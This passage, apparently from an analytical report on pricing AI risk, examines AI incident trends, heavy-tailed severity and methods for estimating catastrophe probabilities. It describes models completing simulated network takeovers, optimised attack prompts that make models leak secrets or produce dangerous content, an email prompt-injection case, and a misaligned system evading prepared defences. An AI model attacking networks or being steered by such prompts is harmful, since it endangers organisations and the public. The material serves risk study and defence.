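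This exception shows how much the result depends on news reports and lawsuits, which are poor measures of how often AI fails. Trout and colleagues suspect that journalists increasingly ignore AI failures as they become routine. If so, recorded incidents per use would fall even without the technology becoming safer.

Their only comparison within a single company shows a much smaller improvement. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%. This may understate the improvement, because a company that invests more in detection will find more violations.

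The estimate has other weaknesses. Three annual values are too few to establish a trend. The incident index mixes actual harm with misuse that companies stopped and allegations that no court has tested. The amount of text processed overstates the growth in use, because newer models often generate a lot of text while reasoning, and Google runs AI on every search. The usage data mostly cover consumers, although the study is mainly about business agents, and businesses have good reasons to keep their failures quiet. Incidents per use have probably fallen, but the 80% figure is very uncertain.

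Even if the figure is right, the number of incidents almost quadrupled. If the share of incidents that become catastrophes stayed the same, the expected number of catastrophes almost quadrupled too. That share would have had to fall by about 73% to keep the expected number from rising.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) draws a gloomier conclusion from a similar rise in incidents. It cites Stanford's *AI Index*, which counted 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, and argues that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can assure its safety. The two readings are compatible. A business deciding whether to adopt an agent should care about failures per use, while a government worried about catastrophes should care more about the total number of failures.

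### Are the worst incidents getting worse?

Trout and colleagues think AI failures become more severe as capabilities grow. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and a tribunal later ordered the airline to pay the customer about C$800. In 2025, a Minnesota solar company sued Google, alleging that false statements in an AI search summary had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts. Families have also filed wrongful-death suits against AI companies, each of which could settle for millions or tens of millions of dollars.

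The largest incident tends to become more severe as incidents accumulate, even if the severity distribution doesn't change. With α = 1, four times as many incidents typically make the largest one about four times as severe. The rise from C$800 to tens of millions is thousands of times greater than a fourfold increase.

But this comparison covers only a few famous cases, and the recent figures are claims rather than payments. It also leaves out older kinds of AI, such as the pricing algorithm that led the property company Zillow to overpay for houses. Zillow wrote down their value by about $300 million in 2021. Severity has probably risen for chatbots and agents, but nobody has measured by how much.

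The severity of AI failures could plausibly keep rising. Trout and colleagues cite experiments in which agents' capabilities improved faster than their reliability, and companies tend to give more capable agents more important work. Incidents per use can therefore fall while the tail grows heavier, as seems to have happened in nuclear power after 1980.

### Why past losses are a poor basis for prices

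The length of task that AI agents can complete will grow eightfold during a one-year insurance policy if it keeps doubling every four months. The customer's use of AI also changes during that year. Trout and colleagues report anecdotal evidence that a company's use jumps once it moves from a trial to normal operation, so its revenue or number of employees is a poor measure of its exposure.

*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* notes that AI agents have no systematic claims history, so it sets the size of losses by scenario, as early insurers of cyber attacks, terrorism and pandemics did.

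Trout and colleagues propose starting with severity × probability × use, then adjusting for the system's safeguards, the industry and the chance of simultaneous losses. They would estimate the probability by testing the customer's current system on realistic tasks. They would estimate the severity of the worst losses partly through red teaming, in which testers try to make the system do as much damage as possible.

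Testing has the great advantage of measuring the system that the customer runs. But by the rule of three, 10,000 test tasks without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. At a rate just below that, a company that runs a million tasks a day would still have nearly 300 failures a day. And red teaming reveals only the worst outcome that the testers managed to cause, which may be much less severe than the worst possible one. These tests are therefore better for pricing ordinary failures than for estimating the tail.

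### A sudden jump in hacking ability

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking skills. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on expert-level exercises that no model could complete before April 2025. Mythos Preview solved 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts.

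On average, Mythos Preview completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model. The rate of complete network takeovers, which require all 32 steps, rose more sharply, from zero to 30%. Small improvements in reliability at each step can have this effect. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each of 32 independent steps, it finishes the attack 3% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 19% of the time, and at 99%, 72% of the time.

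AISI cautioned that the simulated network had no active defenders and that setting off alarms carried no penalty for the model. Mythos Preview also failed a simulation of an industrial control system. A newer version solved that simulation in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

AISI then built a harder network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). The typical cost per run fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

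*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, that no humans defended the network, and that a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The results therefore don't show that these models could break into a well-defended company. They are still good evidence of rapid change, since an older model failed every time on the same network.

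### The delay before attacks rose

The record of real attacks changed later than the test results. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, mentions sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that its launch had not led to a cyber catastrophe. Martin's *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) reported that in September software makers were fixing vulnerabilities at record rates, but nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. By early November, officials still hadn't seen a corresponding rise in exploitation, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026).

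On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre announced "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Someone relying on attack counts would have seen little sign of trouble for about five months after the April tests.

Mythos didn't necessarily cause the rise. In *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, Martin (2026) explained that the NCSC blamed publicly available attack software, which criminals combine with cheap open models or illegally resold access to better ones. The software makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but it exploits no new weaknesses. The agency said that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, and that the attacks are noisy and so fairly easy to detect.

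So far, the clearest change is in the frequency of attacks. If the additional attacks have the same severity distribution as the old ones, catastrophes will become more frequent in the same proportion. If they mostly come from unskilled criminals attacking small, badly defended firms, the number of attacks will rise much faster than the risk of catastrophe. But the risk could rise faster than the number of attacks if software that searches exhaustively finds the one forgotten password that opens a large company's network.

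The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says AI is unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but is highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. The agency sounded more alarmed in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published on the same day as AISI's December results. It warned that the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

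### Perrier's threshold model

Some changes might not appear in the incident record until a catastrophe happens. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, models an AI system with a control parameter k, which could stand for computing power, autonomy or the intensity of attacks on the system. The system stays in a safe state, with zero loss, while k is below a critical value k_c. If k rises above k_c, the safe state disappears and the system moves to a harmful one. Random fluctuations in k may push it past this threshold.

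In the main version of the model, the loss above the threshold grows as (k − k_c)^q, where q is a positive constant. A loss greater than y therefore requires k to pass the threshold by an amount proportional to y^(1/q):

P(loss > y) = P(k > k_c + C × y^(1/q))

where C is another constant. If k has a power-law tail with exponent a, the losses follow a power law with α = a/q. For example, a = 2 and q = 2 give α = 1. But if k follows a normal distribution, the losses don't follow a power law. In this version, the power law comes from the assumption about k, and the threshold alone does not create it.

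The model is also mathematically inconsistent. Under Perrier's theorem, the chance of a very large loss is almost the same as the chance of crossing the threshold. This holds only if the extra distance beyond k_c shrinks to zero as the loss grows, but in the formula above that distance increases.

If the loss instead grew without limit as k fell toward the threshold, almost any distribution of k would produce a power law. But a system just past the threshold would then do more harm than one far beyond it, and it is hard to see why AI would behave that way.

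Perrier calls it a toy model and uses no data. Nobody has identified a parameter like k for AI, let alone its critical value. But the basic idea is useful for showing how little a clean record can reveal. Suppose k is normally distributed each year with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold starts 4 above the average. k then has about a 1 in 32,000 chance of crossing the threshold in the first year. If the average rises by 0.5 a year, the chance reaches 1 in 44 in the fifth year and 16% in the seventh, but there is still a 97% chance that the first five years pass without any loss.

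Perrier recommends monitoring such parameters and keeping them away from their thresholds. AISI's tests provide similar monitoring for hacking and can detect a new ability before criminals use it, but they don't show how much ability it would take to cause a catastrophe.

### What may still be predictable

Insurers have coped with changing technologies before. US road deaths per mile fell by 90% over the 20th century. In anaesthesia, a patient's chance of dying fell tenfold between the 1970s and the 1990s, to 1 in 100,000, and the share of malpractice claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Both the rate and the severity of harm changed, but Trout and colleagues consider anaesthesia one of insurance's successes.

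These changes were slow enough that last year's data were still nearly right, since a tenfold fall over 20 years is about 11% a year. AI incidents per use fell much faster, by about 56% a year on Trout and colleagues' indices. They also estimate that the cycle of development, deployment and learning takes about eight months for AI agents and ten years for cars. AI developers can therefore correct mistakes much sooner, but the incident record also goes out of date much faster.

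Trout and colleagues add that insurers priced nuclear accidents accurately by the 1970s despite very little data, probably because they employed engineers and inspected the plants. This suggests that technical knowledge can partly replace a long accident record. But nuclear policies capped payouts, so an insurer could price them well without knowing the chance of a disaster on the scale of Fukushima.

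An analyst can also model the causes of change instead of assuming that nothing changes:

expected incidents = use × incidents per use

The second factor, incidents per use, can depend on capabilities and safeguards. The analyst then has to assume only that these relationships are stable, not that the number of incidents is. If the trends from 2023 to 2025 continued for another year, use would grow 4.4-fold and incidents per use would fall by 56%, so incidents would roughly double. Projecting incidents this way is better than using an average of past years, but a new ability or a new kind of attack could break the relationships.

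In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this approach with methods health agencies use to track diseases. They corrected incident counts for reporting delays, use and media attention, then looked for points where the pattern changed. For self-driving cars, they had 75 incidents from 2014 to 2025 and measured use by miles driven in California. Incident rates went through cycles of crisis and recovery. For deepfakes, they estimated use from the popularity of eight open-source programs and found a lasting shift to a different level.

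They concluded that no such model can measure risk adequately on its own, and that experts should instead use it to judge which phase a type of harm is in, such as "rare occurrence" or "endemic and unmitigated". One obstacle is that self-driving incidents took an average of 170 days to be reported, and in that time the length of tasks that AI agents can complete grows by a factor of about 2.6. The method also deals mainly with how often incidents happen, so an analyst would still need a separate model of severity.

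Safeguards may do more to make severity predictable. In a German survey that Trout and colleagues cite, cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years among firms with cyber insurance and by 250% across the economy. Insurers often require better security, which may explain part of the difference, but they also prefer customers whose security is already good.

The "rule of two" is a safeguard that allows an AI agent at most two of three dangerous powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and communicating with outsiders or making important changes. Under this rule, an attacker who hides instructions in an email can't use the agent that reads it to find private data and send it out. A company can also limit how much money an agent can move without human approval. This caps the loss from one agent even if nobody knows α, but it doesn't cap the total when agents fail together.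 If 10,000 agents, each with a $20,000 limit, share a fault, they could lose $200 million.

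## Estimates of extreme AI risk and the data behind them

Nobody seems to have published a severity tail fitted to AI incidents. People estimating extreme AI risk have instead used incident counts, expert opinion, invented scenarios or tests of the models themselves. In this section, "catastrophe" means more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or social harm on a similar scale, which is the threshold from the largest of the expert surveys below.

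### Severity scores for AI incidents

The closest thing to a severity dataset for AI is MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, in which a language model scores each AI Incident Database entry from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) in each of 13 categories of harm. An interactive chart shows how many incidents reach each score every year, either in one category or by the highest score in any category. Some categories have almost no incidents scored above negligible, and direct environmental damage has only one. For toxic and malicious content, the share of negligible scores has fallen over the past seven years.

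MIT reports that the language model agrees with the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts agree with each other, and says details will follow in an article. That may be good enough for studying broad trends, but a tail estimate depends on the few most severe entries. Suppose 10 of 1,600 incidents are truly catastrophic and the model wrongly gives the top score to 1% of the others. There would be about 16 false catastrophes, more than the number of real ones. A person could easily fix this particular problem by checking every entry with a top score by hand.

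The scale itself is a bigger obstacle. To estimate a tail exponent, an analyst has to know how many times larger one harm is than another, and a step on an ordered scale doesn't provide that. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the expert survey, has published full definitions for a similar five-step scale. Suppose that one in ten incidents that are at least severe (step 4) turn out to be catastrophic (step 5). The implied α depends on the type of harm:

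| Type of harm | Severe starts at | Catastrophic starts at | Implied α |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deaths | 100 | 1 million | 0.25 |
| Financial loss | $100 million | $100 billion | 0.33 |
| Privacy | Data on 1 million people | "Total surveillance state" | None |

The same counts imply one exponent for deaths and another for money. They imply none for privacy, because nobody can say how many times worse a surveillance state is than a large data breach. Using each incident's highest score in any category combines these different harms into one number, so an accident that kills 500 people and a leak of two million people's data both score 4.

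An analyst could avoid the problem by using the actual figures for only deaths, or only money, instead of the steps. Henderson and colleagues did something like this for cyber events by counting victims. But few entries in the AI Incident Database have a reliable loss figure, and those that do are probably not typical. The scores are more useful for finding incidents worth a closer look.

### Forecasts of incident counts

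In 2019 the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy collected examples of past AI failures and predicted that failures would become more frequent and more serious as AI became more capable. He did not estimate a rate or a severity distribution. He also warned that a single failure of a superintelligent system could be catastrophic, but he based this mostly on an argument about what such a system could do rather than on the past failures.

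Later forecasts use more statistics but predict only the number of incidents. In January 2026 a hackathon team fitted a Poisson regression to the yearly totals in the AI Incident Database. The model multiplies the expected count by the same factor each year, but the team let the factor change once, in 2021, when growth sped up. They also gave recent years more weight and, because many incidents enter the database late, scaled up the latest year's total. The model projects 6 to 11 times as many recorded incidents a year by 2030.

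The forecast implies growth of 43% to 62% a year. The Stanford count of incidents grew by about 55% in both 2024 and 2025, so the forecast roughly continues the recent trend. When the team tested the method on 2022 to 2024, the method did not always beat a simple extension of the recent average, though it did much better in 2024, when incidents surged. The trend also depends on who records incidents. One person compiles about half of the database's reports, so the trend could change if that person left.

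Even a perfect forecast of the number of incidents would be little help in predicting catastrophes, because nobody knows what share of incidents become catastrophes. That share will probably also change over time, since the team expects some kinds of incident to increase faster than others.

### A survey of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed set of probabilities. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study ran in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 AI risks, the experts divided 100 points among the five steps of severity, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. They did this once assuming business as usual and once assuming that companies and governments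 make "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce the risks.

These are the five risks with the highest average severity:

| Risk | Average severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
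| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | 5–10% |

Under business as usual, the average chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With mitigations, it was above 10% for five risks and at least 5% for all 24.

The intervals reflect only how much the averages might change with a different sample of similar experts, and leave out the much larger uncertainty about how far the experts as a group might be from the truth.

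Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported a "one-in-five chance" that AI would gain dangerous weapons capabilities or cause mass harm that could kill millions. This misreads the top two rows, though understandably, because an outcome could also count as catastrophic without killing anyone, through a $100 billion loss or something like a global breakdown of trust. The experts also considered the total harm from each risk over five years, so a million small frauds could add up to a catastrophe. The survey results are therefore not exceedance probabilities for a single incident.

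The experts' estimate for environmental harm was far from an extrapolation of incident data. They gave such harm a 12% chance of becoming catastrophic even with mitigations, although the tracker contains only one incident with more than negligible direct damage. One expert cited the energy and resources that AI infrastructure will continue to use. That kind of harm builds up gradually and would never appear in a database of incidents.

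#### What the averages hide

The average severity treats the steps as if they were equally far apart. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* gives an example in which the chances of the five steps, from negligible to catastrophic, are 20%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5%. The average is 2.55, and the catastrophic step contributes only 0.25 of it, or 10%. If the harm is financial, catastrophes account for 77% of the expected loss, even if every catastrophic loss is the minimum $100 billion and every other loss is the maximum for its step. The equal spacing is why the averages in the first column of the survey results are almost identical while the chances of catastrophe range from 13% to 21.5%. For extreme outcomes, the chance of the top step is therefore the relevant figure, not the average.

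The chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 depends partly on whether the 24 risks tend to occur together. If they were independent, it would be at least 89%. If they all tended to happen together, it could be as low as 21.5%, the figure for the most likely risk. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how the risks combine, and they warn against inferring a high overall probability because the outcomes are probably correlated. Several of the risks also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

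#### Are the experts right?

The 272 experts came from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds. But 79% were from Europe or North America, and some had nominated themselves. The researchers invited 826 people through the two recruitment channels they could track, and 20% of those people completed the survey. People who worry about AI are probably more willing to fill in a long survey about its risks. The experts rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so each average comes from 34 to 163 people, who may be especially worried about their own subject.

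Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems and add that experts in a subject often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. They describe the results as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies. Disagreement was greatest about the tails, especially for risks such as misalignment that have no historical base rate.

Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower figures, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but they used a threshold of 800 million deaths. Under a power law for deaths, an α between about 0.6 and 1.1 would reconcile those figures with 21.5% for a million deaths. These are ordinary values for a heavy tail, and the estimate for wars is in the same range, so the two groups may disagree less than it appears. The comparison is rough because the 21.5% covers a single risk and includes catastrophes that kill nobody.

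We will not be able to check the survey's estimate soon. A 21.5% chance over five years is a rate of about one catastrophe every 21 years, so the first year had a 95% chance of passing without one. By the rule of three, rejecting that rate would take about 60 years without a catastrophe. For some harms, it would also be hard to agree on whether a catastrophe had happened.

### Scenarios priced by underwriters

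*Dark Speculation* proposes a way to estimate losses that have never occurred, building on an existing exercise in terrorism insurance. The US Treasury asked each insurer to estimate its losses from a hypothetical car bomb in Atlanta containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium. The Treasury specified the street corner, the time and the wind direction.

*Dark Speculation* would make this a continuous process for AI:

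1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. Meanwhile, the underwriters update their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. The agency adds the imagined and observed risks together.
5. It publishes the story and the new estimate.
6. It writes another story and repeats the process.

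One of the paper's stories is about a terrorist who uses an AI model to choose a nerve agent and then spreads it in 20 New York subway cars. The story has to include at least one point where a different decision would have prevented the disaster, so that the exercise also suggests ways to reduce the risk.

For each event type, the expected annual loss is the event's rate times its average cost. Suppose that observed AI incidents cost $1 billion a year, and that the underwriters have priced three scenarios:

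| | Events per year | Average cost | Expected annual loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Observed incidents | | | $1 billion |
| Scenario A | 1 in 50 | $25 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Scenario B | 1 in 200 | $200 billion | $1 billion |
| Scenario C | 1 in 1,000 | $500 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Total | | | $3 billion |

An analyst who used only the record would estimate $1 billion, a third of the total. An analyst who had no formal process, and thought of each scenario with probability π, would underestimate the total by (1 − π) × $2 billion on average. The table also gives a 0.6% annual chance of catastrophe, which is the combined probability of scenarios B and C.

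All the numbers in the table are invented, and *Dark Speculation* contains no estimate for AI either. It provides a framework and some proofs about when speculating is worthwhile. The proofs mostly assume that the underwriters' errors in estimating losses average out to zero. If their estimates tend to be ten times too high or too low, adding scenarios won't correct that. With terrorism, insurers at least know what buildings cost and how many people work in them. For the Atlanta bomb, they had to estimate only the losses, while the new process also requires estimating a probability, which is harder.

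The amount of detail is another difficulty. The chance that terrorists attack that exact corner at 11 a.m. on that exact Tuesday is practically zero, so the scenario is useful only if it represents a whole class of attacks. The underwriters then have to decide how broad the class is. If they make the classes too narrow, they miss most of the risk, and if the classes overlap, they count some of it twice.

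The method also leaves out catastrophes that nobody has imagined. These could matter for AI, because a misaligned system might avoid the actions that people have prepared for. The paper suggests keeping some scenarios secret for this reason. The model requires the average loss for each event type to be finite, which rules out a pure power law with α of 1 or less.

Even so, we think separating writers from underwriters is a good idea. A vivid story can make an event seem likely, and the underwriters can say that it isn't. *Dark Speculation* treats the separation as protection against both excessive fear and complacency.

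### Extrapolating from tests of models

Unlike reactor engineers and war historians, AI developers can run the same system thousands of times and measure how close it comes to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) uses such tests and extreme-value theory to predict how a model would behave over many more queries than the tests covered.

A model that refuses a dangerous request may still comply once in 10,000 attempts. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability, p. They convert it to a score,

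ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p. They then take the ten highest scores in the test set and fit a straight line:

ln(share of queries that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope a is negative. One query in n should score above the point where this share is 1/n, so the forecast for the highest score among n queries is

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

This treats the scores as having an exponential tail, the ξ = 0 case of the generalized Pareto distribution. In terms of the original probabilities, it means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose that factor is two-thirds, and that the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour:

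| Number of queries | Chance that the worst query produces the behaviour |
| --- | --- |
| 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1 million | 1 in 15 |

A developer who tried 1,000 queries once each would probably see no failures, but among a million queries a user might find one that causes a failure when tried about 15 times.

#### How accurate are the forecasts?

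Jones and colleagues tested several of Anthropic's Claude models on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts, which they compared with results for up to 90,000 queries, or 500,000 in one test that reused queries. They also tried a simpler method that fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of only the highest ten.

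| Forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, simpler method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Highest probability for any query | Factor of 47 | Factor of 235 |
| Share of queries above a given probability | Factor of 6 | Factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | Factor of 19 | Factor of 330 |

Many of these probabilities were extremely small, which makes an error of a factor of 47 less serious than it sounds. The forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake, and they made up 34% of these forecasts, compared with 72% of those from the simpler method.

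Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one specific sentence, because that takes little computation. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled full answers and checked them for a key piece of information. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time.

The method extrapolates by up to three orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues suggest that forecasting for billions of queries would take only slightly more extrapolation, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is six orders of magnitude, twice as many as they tested. They also assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but attackers change their queries when the first ones fail.

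In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found cases where the method fails. They used real user prompts marked as toxic and tried to predict the highest chance that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

They say a forecast is accurate only if the line stays straight beyond the test data and the test set includes the kinds of query that cause the worst failures. In one of their experiments, 0.32% of the prompts were specially optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts has an 87% chance of containing none of these, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the ordinary prompts provides no warning of the attacks. Dragon kings present the same difficulty, but this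 example is small enough to study in a laboratory.

Schwarzer and Niekum's solution is to train the model so that its worst scores fall closer to the line. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecasts by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. A model could learn to have predictable scores without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its answer. They checked for this in one version of the game and found no leaks in more than 8,000 longer answers. But they trained only models with up to 8 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading ones.

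#### Other ways to measure rare behaviour

Researchers have also tried to estimate tail probabilities with less extrapolation. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep the ones that produce the most extreme responses, and search for similar prompts that produce even more extreme ones. If each of three rounds keeps the top 10%, and 20% of the final prompts produce responses past the threshold, the probability that a random prompt does so is 0.1³ × 0.2, or 1 in 5,000. Like an event tree, this method multiplies several probabilities that are large enough to measure.

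Eshra and colleagues applied the method to 12 models with as few as 200 evaluations. In their paper, a "severe" response is an extremely long or repetitive one, which wastes computing power but isn't catastrophic. The prompts are artificial strings of tokens, so the results are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often users will see the behaviour. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI's simulations of deployment, by contrast, use realistic conversations but can't measure very rare behaviour precisely.

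*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable predictions of the worst-case risk on unseen queries. It used 30% of a set of 7,725 queries to predict the other 70%, a group only 2.3 times as large, which is much easier than predicting the risk in a deployment a thousand times larger than the test. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) studies outputs with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. It finds that wrongly treating parts of a model's internal activity as independent mostly makes rare outputs look more likely than they are.

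#### From behaviour to harm

All of these methods estimate how often a model does something, and not how much harm follows. To get from one to the other, we need

catastrophes per year = uses per year × chance of the behaviour per use × escalation probability

Suppose people send a model a billion queries a day, and one in 10 billion produces usable instructions for a weapon. That happens about 37 times a year. If one in 1,000 of those cases leads to a catastrophe, we should expect one every 27 years. If one in a million does, we should expect one every 27,000 years. Testing the model more thoroughly would improve the estimate of how often it produces such instructions, but not of how often they lead to a catastrophe, because that depends on who is asking, whether they have a laboratory, and whether anyone stops them.

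### Which premises each method avoids

Extrapolating from small incidents to catastrophes requires shared causes, a known tail shape, a stationary process and a long, representative record. Each of the four methods avoids some of these requirements but adds others.

| Method | Premises it avoids | What it needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Incident-count forecasts | Tail shape | Steady trends in use and reporting; shared causes, if used to predict catastrophes |
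| Expert survey | All four | Experts whose probabilities are roughly right |
| Scenarios with underwriting | Shared causes, tail shape, long record | Scenarios that cover most of the risk; good estimates of rates and losses |
| Tests of models | Long record | A straight tail; realistic queries; a model and users that don't change |

The expert survey avoids the most premises, but only because it doesn't specify how the experts should reach their numbers. An expert who thinks "incidents are rising fast, so a catastrophe must be getting closer" has used at least two of the premises without stating them. The experts' written reasons let other people see which of them argued this way.

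Inferences from tests of models also depend partly on shared causes. Near-failures and failures involve the same behaviour in the same model, so they are much more closely connected than a bus crash and a biological attack. But the optimised attacks in Schwarzer and Niekum's experiment show that the worst failures can come from a different kind of query. Stationarity is easier to deal with because the developer can repeat the tests on each new model, although it can't run them on next year's users.

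Testing has the advantage that a developer can check its forecasts within days. Jones and colleagues measured the errors in their forecasts, and Schwarzer and Niekum found cases where the method failed. Nobody can check the expert survey's 21.5% or an underwriter's one-in-200 scenario in this way.

The methods would probably work better together. In the subway scenario, tests could estimate how often a model would help the terrorist choose a nerve agent, though the estimate might be off by a factor of ten or more. Chemists and police could then judge how likely the terrorist would be to make the agent and release it without being caught. This resembles the insurers' approach of multiplying severity, probability and use, and nuclear engineers' event trees. But nuclear engineers can test most of the pumps and generators on the path, whereas here only the first step is easy to test.
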